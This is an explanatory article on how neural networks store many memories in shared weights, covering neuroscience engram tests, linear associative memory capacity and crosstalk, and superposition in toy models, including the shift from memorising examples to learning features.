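# Distributed storage and functional specificity in deep networks: how memories share weights without interfering

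## What it means for a network to store a memory

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples in the training data, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The weights therefore store whatever the network has learned, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, what a cat looks like, or sometimes a whole paragraph from the training text. Engineers do not assign a place to each of these, and a single weight usually helps produce many different outputs.

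Even so, researchers can often weaken or remove one thing a network has learned while most of the rest keeps working. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "functional specificity within distributed storage". Storage is distributed when each memory uses many weights and each weight serves many memories. It is functionally specific when changing one memory's component changes the behaviour associated with that memory and little else. It is not obvious that a network can have both properties.

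### Weights, activations and layers

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, the vector x, and computes a new vector z = Wx, where W is a grid of weights, or matrix. Each number in z is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x, with weights from one row of W. A fixed non-linear function then acts on z before the next layer receives it. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each output coordinate of a layer's linear step a neuron, and its value for a given input its activation. In the paper's terms, the vectors of all d activations make up a d-dimensional activation space. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay the same.

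A layer can be treated as a look-up device that takes in one activation pattern, the key k, and returns another, the value v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The ICLR blog post *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* uses these terms to explain how Meng and colleagues edited facts in language models in 2022. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" produces a certain key at one of the model's middle layers, and the matrix there turns it into a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". The fact is stored in how the whole matrix transforms that key, not in any single entry of W.

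### Three things called a memory

A memory in a network is something the network learned and can express again. This definition covers quite different kinds of memory, and studies in this field do not all test the same one.

A fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, links a subject to information about it. Researchers test it with a prompt, and they can check an edit for damage by asking about other landmarks. A category is much broader. Kwon and colleagues use "cat" in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their target set, the inputs that express the memory, consists of the cat pictures, and their reference set, the inputs whose behaviour should stay the same, consists of the other nine classes. A single training example, meaning one photograph or passage of text that had its own effect on the weights, is narrower than either a fact or a category.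 Such examples matter most in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of designated training data.

Success in removing one kind of memory does not imply success in removing another. Removing the category "cat" should make the network fail on cats it has never seen, but removing one cat photograph should leave it able to recognise cats, including very similar ones. The other cat pictures therefore move from the target set to the reference set.

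The neuroscientist Peter Dayan asked Jea Kwon, a lead author on *AI Engram*, which type of memory he was looking for. In the post *A Structural View of AI Engrams* (2026), Kwon answers that he is looking for a structure that all types share: the difference between the weights before and after learning. He calls this unfinished thinking. Weights can change without any visible change in output, so on this view a network can hold a memory trace that its output doesn't show.

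### Local and distributed storage

The simplest way to store many items would be to give each its own unit, like the "grandmother cell" neuroscientists joke about, which responds only to one's grandmother. Under such local storage, removing a memory is easy and leaves the others intact, but a layer with d units can hold only d items. Local storage is also brittle. Gabora (2002), in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Creative Process*, points out that if each item sat in just one location, as in a computer, a new experience could call up an old one only if the two were identical, which never happens.

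Recordings from human brains do not support a strict version of the grandmother cell. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a hippocampal neuron that fires for aeroplanes and also for Leslie Nielsen, who acted in the film *Airplane!*

Storage can be more or less distributed. At one extreme, every item uses every location, and Gabora notes that the stored items interfere with one another. Between the extremes, each item uses a limited group of locations, and the groups overlap. A memory can occupy a tiny share of a network and still be distributed. The ICLR post describes work by Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), who took 0.01% of the weights from a language model trained for a specific task, transplanted them into the original model,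 and recovered over 95% of the performance on that task. In a model with 100 million weights, that would be 10,000 weights.

Superposition means that patterns overlap, so the same units carry several items, often more items than there are units. The term covers two situations that are easy to confuse.

Superposition in activations concerns what a single vector contains. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with a layer of two neurons that has to represent red, green and blue. The layer can assign the colours three directions at equal angles in the plane: (1, 0) for red, (−1/2, √3/2) for green and (−1/2, −√3/2) for blue. The vector for a mixed colour is the sum of its parts, so different colours can give the same vector. A dark red, with one third of the full amount of red and nothing else, gives (1/3, 0). So does a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the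 green and blue parts cancel most of the red. If at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each vector stands for exactly one colour. Sparsity is the condition that only a few features are active at a time.

Superposition in weights means that one matrix stores many associations in the same entries. For example, the same matrix W has to map the Eiffel Tower's key to a value that leads to Paris and the Colosseum's key to one that leads to Rome. The two keys need never occur together, so there may be no activation vector that mixes them. Kwon and colleagues refer to this kind of superposition when they describe memory traces as superposed in overlapping directions of the weights. It can cause crosstalk, the unwanted contribution of other stored memories when the network reads one.

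Even when two memories share every weight, it can be possible to change one without changing the other. For example, a neuron with two weights, a and b, outputs a + b for the input (1, 1) and a − b for the input (1, −1). Changing either weight alone changes both outputs. But raising both weights by 1 raises the first output by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, because the two changes cancel. In this example, changing only one memory requires changing both weights together.

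Suppose a third input, (1, 0), is added, whose output is a. Keeping this output fixed means a cannot change, and keeping a − b fixed as well means b cannot change either, so no change to the weights can affect only the output for (1, 1). Two weights can keep two memories separately adjustable, but not three. Trained networks hold far more items than any one layer has inputs, so they cannot keep every memory exactly separate. How close they come is an empirical question.

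### From Semon's engram to distributed representations

Richard Semon, a German physician and biologist, named the physical trace of a memory the "engram" in 1904. As Engelhardt and Levy (2023) explain in *The memory engram*, he used the word for the permanent change that a stimulus leaves in nervous tissue. He called the writing of an engram "engraphy" and its passage from a latent to a manifest state "ecphory", which today would be called recall. Other scientists ignored his work for a long time, allegedly because he also believed that organisms inherit memories.

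Karl Lashley then searched for an engram by training rats to run a maze, cutting out pieces of cortex of different sizes from different places, and testing whether the rats still knew the route. The impairment grew with the amount of tissue he removed but did not depend on where he removed it (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020, *Memory engrams*). Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, reconstructs two principles that Lashley drew from this work. Equipotentiality holds that any area of the cortex can serve learning and remembering as well as any other. Mass action holds that the extent of an injury matters and its position does not. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley had narrowed his conclusion slightly by 1950, when he held that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

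Lashley's rat experiments are weaker evidence for distributed storage than their fame suggests. Josselyn and Tonegawa offer two other explanations for his results. A rat can solve a well-learned maze by several strategies, so it may still perform well after losing one brain region, and Lashley may also have damaged the wrong region for a spatial memory. His student Donald Hebb proposed a more workable idea, the cell assembly. Neurons that are active together during an experience strengthen their connections, so part of the group can later reactivate the whole, and losing some of the neurons degrades the memory gradually.

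Kwon and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton's 1984 work on distributed representations, along with more recent studies, to support the point that learned parameters in artificial networks take part in many behaviours at once. They say this is why isolating a single trace in a network has long been intractable.

### Four tests of a memory trace

Weights related to cats are easy to find, but showing that they are the trace of "cat" requires a standard of proof, which Kwon and colleagues borrow from neuroscience. They name four requirements (specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity) and later express them as algebraic conditions on the weights. Josselyn and Tonegawa, whom they cite, divide the animal evidence somewhat differently, but each of the four requirements has a corresponding animal experiment.

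A memory's trace is specific only if it has no effect on anything outside that memory. The cat component, for example, must do nothing when the input is a lorry. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* describes an experiment that tested this kind of specificity in animals. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained animals to stay on a rotating rod, used a light-sensitive protein to mark the synapses that the training had strengthened, and then disrupted those synapses with light. The animals lost the skill but performed no worse on a different task they had learned earlier.

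Reactivation requires the trace to bring back the internal state that belongs to the memory. Mark Mayford's group tagged the neurons that were active while mice learned to associate a tone with a foot shock. Three days later, they put the mice back in the same chamber. In part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, the neurons active this time overlapped with the tagged ones more than expected by chance. This evidence is correlational, and the overlap in such studies is modest. *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation* (Tomé et al., 2024) gives a range of 10 to 40% between the neurons active at learning and at recall.

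A memory trace is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. Susumu Tonegawa's group gave mice a shock in one chamber and made the hippocampal neurons that were active at the time responsive to light. In a different chamber, the mice behaved normally until the light came on, and then they froze in fear. The light did not cause freezing if the researchers had prevented learning by silencing a downstream region during training. These mice had already learned their fear, whereas Kwon and colleagues want the cat component to give cat recognition to a network that never learned it. A closer match is an experiment in which researchers stimulated a mouse's pathway for one odour together with a pathway for reward or aversion. The mouse afterwards approached or avoided the real odour, although it had never experienced the pairing.

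If a trace is necessary for a memory, removing the trace should remove the behaviour. Sheena Josselyn's group made a small random set of amygdala neurons more likely to join a fear memory by raising their level of a protein that makes neurons more excitable. After training, the group killed those neurons. The mice no longer froze at the tone, but they could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons did not stop mice from freezing.

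A memory trace can remain even when recall fails. Mice given a drug right after training to block protein synthesis showed little fear the next day, yet stimulating the tagged neurons with light brought the fear back, even eight days after training. Josselyn and Tonegawa call such traces silent engrams. Likewise, a network that stops giving an answer after an edit may still store it. Josselyn and Tonegawa also caution that artificial interventions show what an engram can do, not necessarily what it does in normal life.

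### Biological traces overlap

None of these tests requires a memory to have its own neurons, and memories in the brain often share them. Josselyn and Tonegawa's definition allows an engram cell to belong to several engrams at once. Sharing depends largely on timing, because neurons recruited into one memory stay more excitable than their neighbours for some hours, so a second event in that window tends to recruit some of the same cells. In the amygdala this happened when two fearful events were between 30 minutes and 6 hours apart, but not when they were 24 hours apart. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* reports a similar pattern from more recent imaging of that region, which encodes contexts. The neurons for two places overlapped more when mice explored the places 5 hours apart than when they explored them 7 days apart. The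 brain also seems to regulate the amount of sharing. In *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus*, switching off part of the prefrontal cortex while mice explored a second place a week after the first increased the overlap in one hippocampal area and left it unchanged in two others.

When two memories share neurons, the overlap affects behaviour. When researchers trained away one of two linked fears, the other, untreated fear faded too, which is a clear case of interference. But *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* (2021) cites experiments in which silencing the shared cells stopped one memory from triggering the other and left each memory intact. The shared neurons therefore linked the two memories, but neither memory depended on them entirely.

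Shared cells might keep two things apart by firing in different combinations. NYU Langone Health (2026) reported that, in recordings from six mice, about one in four memory cells in the hippocampus served as a common hub, with one firing pattern for incoming signals and another for outgoing ones. The study examined how signals are routed, though, and did not compare the traces of two memories. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest that two memories may instead use different synapses on the same neurons. If so, the analogy with artificial networks has a limit. A synapse corresponds to a weight, and in a layer where every input connects to every neuron, two memories that use the same inputs and the same neurons also use the same weights.

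## Adding memories in one weight matrix and reading one back

Two memories can share every weight in a layer and still be readable one at a time. The simplest model in which this happens is the linear associative memory, a single weight matrix W that turns a key into a value with no non-linear step. Each memory in this model is one association between a key and a value. Teuvo Kohonen and others introduced the model in 1972. It has become popular again as a model of factual recall, partly because layers of trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) have been found to work like key-value memories, as *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. How far large models rely on this kind of storage is an open question, which *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani,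 Lee and Bietti, 2024) leaves to future work. The model is attractive because the interference between memories can be calculated with simple algebra.

### Storage as a sum of outer products

The outer product vkᵀ stores a single pair, a key k and a value v. It is a grid of numbers whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Multiplying the grid by an input x gives v(k·x), where the dot product k·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The output is always a multiple of v, and its size depends on how closely x resembles k. If k has length 1 and x is k itself, the output is exactly v.

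To store n pairs, add up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

For example, take two keys, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with values v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The two outer products sum to a matrix with rows (1.08, 0.64) and (0.44, −0.48). The top-left weight, 1.08, is the sum of 0.6 from the first memory and 0.48 from the second, but the matrix stores only the total.

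Nichani and colleagues note that one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, produces exactly this sum if the objective is only to raise the score of each correct value. Longer training with a more realistic objective produces a different and better matrix.

### Crosstalk when one key goes in

Putting key kⱼ into the matrix gives

W kⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + the sum, over every other memory i, of vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)

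For keys of length 1, the first term is the wanted value vⱼ. The other terms are crosstalk. Each of the other memories adds its value, scaled by the overlap between its key and the input key. In the small example, the two keys have an overlap of 0.6, so reading with k₁ gives v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (1.08, 0.44) instead of v₁ = (0.6, 0.8).

If all the keys were at right angles, every overlap would be zero and there would be no crosstalk. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so if a matrix holds more than d memories, some of their keys must overlap. This overlap can be small when d is large. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions have an overlap that averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 when d is 1,000.

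### Ten thousand memories in a million weights

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and 10,000 memories have random keys and values of length 1. Reading with one key returns the wanted value plus the other 9,999, each scaled by about 0.03. The unwanted values point in nearly unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add, giving 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. The crosstalk vector is about 3.2 long, while the wanted value has length 1, so the output points about 72 degrees away from the wanted value.

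That sounds hopeless, but the reader of the memory doesn't have to use the raw output. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and only needs to choose the right entry. In the linear model, this means taking the dot product of the output with each of the 10,000 candidate values and picking the one with the highest score. The correct value scores 1 plus some noise. The score of a wrong candidate vₘ has three parts:

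- the overlap of vₘ with the correct value, with variance 1/d = 0.001;
- the overlap of vₘ's own key with the key that went in, also with variance 0.001;
- the rest of the crosstalk as it falls along vₘ, which is a sum of about 10,000 products of two small overlaps and has variance n/d² = 0.01.

Together they give a variance of 0.012, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. The correct value must score higher than the highest-scoring wrong candidate. The largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean (log is the natural logarithm throughout). For 10,000 candidates that is 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.47, which is well below a correct score near 1. This estimate is slightly high, since the largest of 10,000 draws averages about 3.85 standard deviations, or 0.42.

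How often this succeeds follows from a formula in Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. They studied a different kind of superposition, in which one activity vector holds a whole sequence of symbols, but the choice among noisy scores is the same. If s is the gap between the correct and wrong average scores, in standard deviations, and there are n candidates, the chance of a correct choice is

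P = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)ⁿ⁻¹ dh

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a normal draw falls below x. The integral runs over all possible noise h on the correct score, and for each one it takes the chance that all n − 1 competitors fall short. When s is zero, it gives 1/n, as a blind guess should. The last column of the table applies this formula to the example, allowing for the slightly larger spread of the wrong scores.

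| Memories stored (d = 1,000) | Length of crosstalk (signal = 1) | Standard deviation of a wrong score | Largest wrong score, by the √(2 log n) rule | Keys that return the right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.47 | practically all |
| 30,000 | 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | about 93% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.5 | about 11% |

With 100,000 memories, recall fails for most keys because at least one wrong candidate outscores the correct one. Recall still does better than a blind guess, which would be right once in 100,000 tries. For a typical key, fewer than a hundred wrong candidates score above the correct one.

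Only the crosstalk along the few candidate directions affects the choice. At 10,000 memories, the total crosstalk is three times as long as the signal, but it is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so it contributes only about a tenth of the signal's length along any one of them.

The same arithmetic shows how storage can be fully distributed and still functionally specific. Barnfield and colleagues observe that adding or removing an association takes only one outer product. With 10,000 memories stored, subtracting vⱼkⱼᵀ changes nearly all of the million weights, each by around 0.001, or about 1% of a typical weight's size. The deleted value's score for its own key drops from about 1 to about 0. For any other memory, the correct value's score changes by the product of two small overlaps, again around 0.001. But this deletion requires the exact key and value, and a trained network contains no list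 of them.

### Exact recall stops at d memories

Some uses require each value to be read back exactly, without crosstalk, so W must satisfy Wkⱼ = vⱼ for every pair. Such a matrix exists if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the corresponding columns of V, then W = VK⁺ is a solution, where K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ is the pseudoinverse of K.

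The pseudoinverse also sums outer products, but it replaces each key with a detector, a vector whose dot product is 1 with its own key and 0 with every other stored key. In the two-key example, the detectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Summing the outer products of the values and their detectors gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.55) and (0.8, −1.35), which returns (0.6, 0.8) for k₁ and (0.8, −0.6) for k₂, with no crosstalk. Subtracting one memory's outer product from such a matrix leaves the outputs for the other stored keys unchanged.

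At most d keys can be linearly independent in d dimensions. Once d independent keys are stored, any further key is a weighted sum of them. Because W is linear, the output for that key must be the same weighted sum of the stored values, so it can't be chosen independently. The same limit applied to the third input in the example of the neuron with two weights.

Exact recall can also amplify input errors, even well below that limit. When two keys of length 1 have an overlap of ρ, each detector has a length of 1/√(1 − ρ²). That is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6, but about 7 for an overlap of 0.99. In the second case, a slight input error along the detector comes out about seven times larger. The cancellation that keeps two very similar memories apart therefore works best when the key at recall is the same as the key at storage.

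### Choosing the best match allows about d²

If the network only has to pick the right value from a fixed list, the limit rises from about d memories to about d². Nichani and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the plain sum of outer products recalls all n random associations once d² exceeds n by a factor that grows like a power of log n. They also trained linear memories and found that the largest set each could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. The gain requires overlapping keys because, as they note, keys at right angles still allow at most d memories.

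The logarithm appears because the correct score must beat the largest of n wrong scores. A wrong score has a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2n log n)/d. Setting this equal to the correct score of 1 gives d² = 2n log n. Barnfield and colleagues proved that this is the exact limit for random Gaussian keys and values as n and d grow. If d² is larger than 2n log n by any fixed proportion, some matrix recalls all n memories, and if it is smaller by a fixed proportion, no matrix does.

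Their proof that a suitable matrix exists shows how to build one. They set aside a small share of the coordinates and store every pair by outer products in the rest. They then find the keys whose margin, the gap between the correct score and the strongest wrong score, is too small. For those keys only, they add outer products in the reserved coordinates, each scaled to the shortfall. To prove that no matrix works below the limit, they write each requirement as an inequality, (vᵢ − vⱼ)·Wkᵢ > 0, which holds when the correct value vᵢ outscores vⱼ. They then find positive multipliers that make a weighted sum of many of the left-hand sides equal zero for every W. If W met all the requirements, that sum would be positive, so no W can meet them all.

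The plain sum of outer products needs d² = 8n log n weights to recall everything, four times as many as the better limit. It recalls the right memory for most keys all the way up to the better limit, but noise also affects the correct scores, and among n keys a few correct scores are unusually low. These low scores hardly matter with 10,000 memories and d = 1,000. Barnfield and colleagues estimate the chance that any memory fails as at most n² exp(−d²/4n), or about 0.001 here. With 30,000 memories and the same d, the typical correct score is 1 and the typical strongest competitor scores 0.81, but about one key in fourteen still gives a wrong answer.

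Trained matrices avoid this waste. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently derived the factor of 2 in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using a statistical-physics calculation on a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of competitors. They also trained matrices with d = 150 and plotted all the scores. The wrong scores kept the same bell shape at every load. Below the limit, the correct scores clustered just above the level the strongest competitor reaches. In the plain sum, the correct scores spread out as widely as the wrong ones, so some memories have far more margin than they need and others have too little.

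For d = 1,000, the two formulas give rough limits of about 13,000 memories for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best possible matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues found that their trained matrices stored more than the large-size formula allows, because the correction to the formula shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3n log log n, which would raise the 46,000 limit to about 67,000. By either estimate, 100,000 memories are too many for any matrix of this size.

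Even then, a good matrix can keep the correct value near the top of the ranking, which may be enough if later layers narrow the choice. Barnfield and colleagues analysed a training rule that compares the correct score with the average of its k strongest competitors. If the correct score is higher than that average, the correct value must be among the top k. When k is 1% of the candidates, their formula gives a limit of about 0.12d² memories, without the logarithmic factor, and the guarantee holds for all but a vanishing fraction of the keys. For d = 1,000, the limit is about 120,000 memories.

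These results assume that every key has its own value. Nichani and colleagues warn that the limit can fall back to about d when many keys share a few values, because crosstalk builds up on those values. Suppose 10,000 random keys in 1,000 dimensions share just two possible answers, with 5,000 keys stored for each. The wrong answer's score then adds up the overlaps between the input key and all 5,000 keys stored with that answer. This sum is random, with a typical size of around 2.2, more than twice the signal. All the crosstalk also falls along the directions of the two answers, which are the only directions that affect the choice between them.

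### Why the Hopfield limit is lower

The best-known figure for the capacity of an associative memory is much smaller, at about 0.138 patterns per neuron. It applies to the network that John Hopfield described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The network has N neurons, each either +1 or −1, and every neuron connects to every other. The weights are again a sum of outer products, but each pattern is both key and value. The network starts from part of a pattern, or a damaged copy, and each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until nothing changes. If recall succeeds, the network settles on the whole pattern.

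Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, calculated that such a network, when very large, can hold up to roughly 0.14N random patterns. Below that limit, the network has stable states that match the stored patterns almost perfectly.

The limit is low because the network has no list of candidates to choose from. It must get nearly every neuron right, and each neuron receives its own crosstalk. With p patterns and N neurons, the input pushing a neuron towards its correct state is 1, and the crosstalk at that neuron has a standard deviation of about √(p/N). At the limit this standard deviation is 0.37, and crosstalk of that size would by itself flip only about 0.4% of the neurons in a perfect copy. But the flipped neurons feed into all the others, and beyond the limit the errors grow until the pattern is lost.

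By that standard, the memory with 10,000 associations would fail badly. If its values were patterns of plus and minus signs, the crosstalk in each coordinate would be about three times the signal, and the output would have the right sign in only about 62% of the coordinates. The output would be useless as a reconstruction, but it would be enough to identify the correct pattern among the 10,000. The correct pattern would agree with the output in about 620 of the 1,000 coordinates, while the closest wrong pattern would agree in only about 560.

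The two kinds of memory also hold different amounts of information. A random Hopfield pattern over 1,000 neurons contains 1,000 bits, whereas a choice among 10,000 candidates contains only about 13 bits. Counting memories without accounting for this difference understates how much the Hopfield network stores. Later "dense" Hopfield networks can hold far more patterns by replacing the plain overlap with a much steeper function of it.

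### Similar keys interfere most

Random keys are the easy case, since no memory has a close neighbour. Now suppose that two keys, kₐ and k_b, have a large overlap ρ. Ignoring all the other memories, kₐ returns vₐ + ρv_b. If c is the overlap between the two values, vₐ scores 1 + ρc and v_b scores ρ + c. The margin is the difference between them:

margin = (1 − ρ)(1 − c)

When the values are unrelated, c is close to zero and the margin is about 1 − ρ. In the example with 10,000 memories, an ordinary competitor reaches at most about 0.47, so when ρ is higher than that, the similar memory is usually the strongest competitor.

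The remaining crosstalk adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 to the gap between the two scores. For two unrelated keys, the gap is 1, or seven standard deviations, so the matrix practically never confuses them. At an overlap of 0.5, the chance that v_b outscores vₐ is about 1 in 5,000. It rises to 1.7% at an overlap of 0.7 and 24% at 0.9, even though the same matrix recalls nearly all of its 10,000 random memories.

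Weak overlap can be just as harmful if all the keys share it. Suppose every pair of keys has a common overlap of 0.1 on top of the random 0.03, perhaps because the same few neurons are active for every input. No single neighbour interferes much, but the standard deviation of a wrong score triples to about 0.33, and the largest of 10,000 wrong scores rises to 1.4. The plain sum of outer products then fails at a load it handled easily with random keys.

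A better matrix can correct much of this. Giorlandino and colleagues note that their limit stays the same for Gaussian keys that vary more in some directions than in others, as long as they vary in every direction. A matrix can shrink the directions in which the keys vary strongly and stretch the others, which makes the problem equivalent to one with evenly spread keys. The plain sum doesn't do this, so its performance on correlated keys is a poor guide to what a trained layer can do.

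Overlap causes confusion only when similar keys are paired with different values. If two similar photographs should both lead to "cat", their keys share the same value v, and the first key returns (1 + ρ)v. The second memory reinforces the first, but it also makes the first harder to remove, because subtracting the first outer product still leaves the first key returning ρv from the second.

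## How sparse inputs and thresholds suppress interference

In a linear memory, every stored item adds something to every reading. A non-linear step such as ReLU can set small unwanted contributions to exactly zero, and this works best when inputs are sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a particular person. Suppose a layer has to pass on two features, with values a and b between 0 and 1, using only one number. It can send h = a − b, which represents the features in opposite directions. The next layer reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h equals a, so the first reading is a and the second is ReLU(−a) = 0. The same holds if only the second is active, so the features don't interfere as long as they aren't active together.

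The scheme fails when both features are active. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the readings are 0.5 and 0. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the layer passes on only the first feature and always reads zero for the second, the average squared error is p/3. If it stores both, the average squared error is p²/3, because errors arise only when both features are active. At p = 0.05, storing both therefore produces one-twentieth as much error as storing one. At p = 1 the two errors are equal, and adding a constant bias makes storing one feature better, because the bias can supply the average value of the other.

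### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to see whether gradient descent finds such arrangements by itself. Their main model has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x lists n feature values, h has only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and x′ is the network's attempt to recover x. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i, and the network reads the feature back by taking the dot product of Wᵢ with h and adding a bias bᵢ. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

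L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A network without the ReLU kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra features, starting with the less important, and at first arranged them in opposite pairs like a and b above.

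When inputs are sparse, few have more than one active feature. If five features are each active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and only 2% have more. Inputs with one active feature therefore dominate the loss, and on those inputs crosstalk can only produce a false reading of a feature that should be zero. ReLU removes negative crosstalk by setting negative scores to zero, the correct value. A negative bias also removes small positive crosstalk by pushing it below zero before the ReLU acts.

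Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features to represent in one dimension, then varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The best solution changed abruptly between ignoring that feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two dimensions and 5% activity, the network arranges the features as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, and all other pairs have an overlap of −0.81. The table gives the scores before any bias or ReLU, for directions of length 1 and active features at full strength.

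| Active features | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes two of the four unwanted scores. A bias of −0.31 would remove the other two, but it would also cut the correct score to 0.69. Longer vectors can make up for this. With vectors 20% longer and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 scores 1 again and its neighbours score zero. However, this also shrinks weak signals. A feature at half strength scores 0.28, and one below about 0.31 scores zero. The trained networks fell in between, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

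No bias can correct the last row of the table, because feature 2 is absent but scores higher than the two features that are present. Any threshold that removed it would remove them as well. It therefore matters which features are next to each other. When features tended to occur together, the networks of Elhage and colleagues placed them at right angles if there was room. If there wasn't, they placed them side by side, as with features 1 and 2 in the table, where both come out a little too strong but nothing else does. With even less room, the network merged the two into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposing directions.

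Thresholds protect a network from interference only on inputs like those it was trained on. An attacker can disturb one feature by slightly activating many others, chosen so that their crosstalk adds up. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks.

Superposition can also support computation. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Without superposition, each feature would need two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure about the neat geometry.

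### When the stored items are training examples

These networks were trained on a practically unlimited supply of examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the same model on fixed datasets of T examples. They used 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, and rescaled every example to length 1. An average example therefore had ten active features, and only about one pair in a hundred shared an active feature. Most of the experiments used two hidden dimensions so that the vectors could be plotted.

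With a small dataset, the feature directions formed a messy scatter, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. Thresholds make this possible because a neuron with a bias and a ReLU outputs zero on one side of a straight line across the plane, and a straight line can separate any one corner of a polygon from all the others. Each example's features can therefore switch on only at that example's corner. In principle, two dimensions can hold any number of non-overlapping examples this way, but only with unlimited numerical precision. With 100 corners, the neighbouring example already scores 99.8% as much as the correct one, leaving a margin of 0.2%.

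With a large dataset, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. It therefore reconstructed individual examples poorly, but the five features also applied to examples outside the training data.

Between the two regimes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean shape, and the error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. In the original runs, the middle regime began at roughly 700 examples and the large-data regime at about 5,000. Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment in a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes, but with boundaries at about 100 and 20,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain this difference, so the existence of the transition is better established than the dataset sizes at which it occurs. Marius Hobbhahn also found the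 transition with fewer, less sparse features and with other loss functions.

Jermyn then tested what determines when a network switches from storing individual training examples to storing features. The transition did not move when he changed the strength of the training penalty on large weights, which could have mattered because it would limit how sharply the network can separate neighbouring corners. It did move when he changed the sparsity, and each time it occurred once the dataset contained each feature about ten times. This suggests that a network needs examples of a feature in several different combinations before it can distinguish the feature from the examples that contain it. The pattern was less clear for networks with more hidden dimensions.

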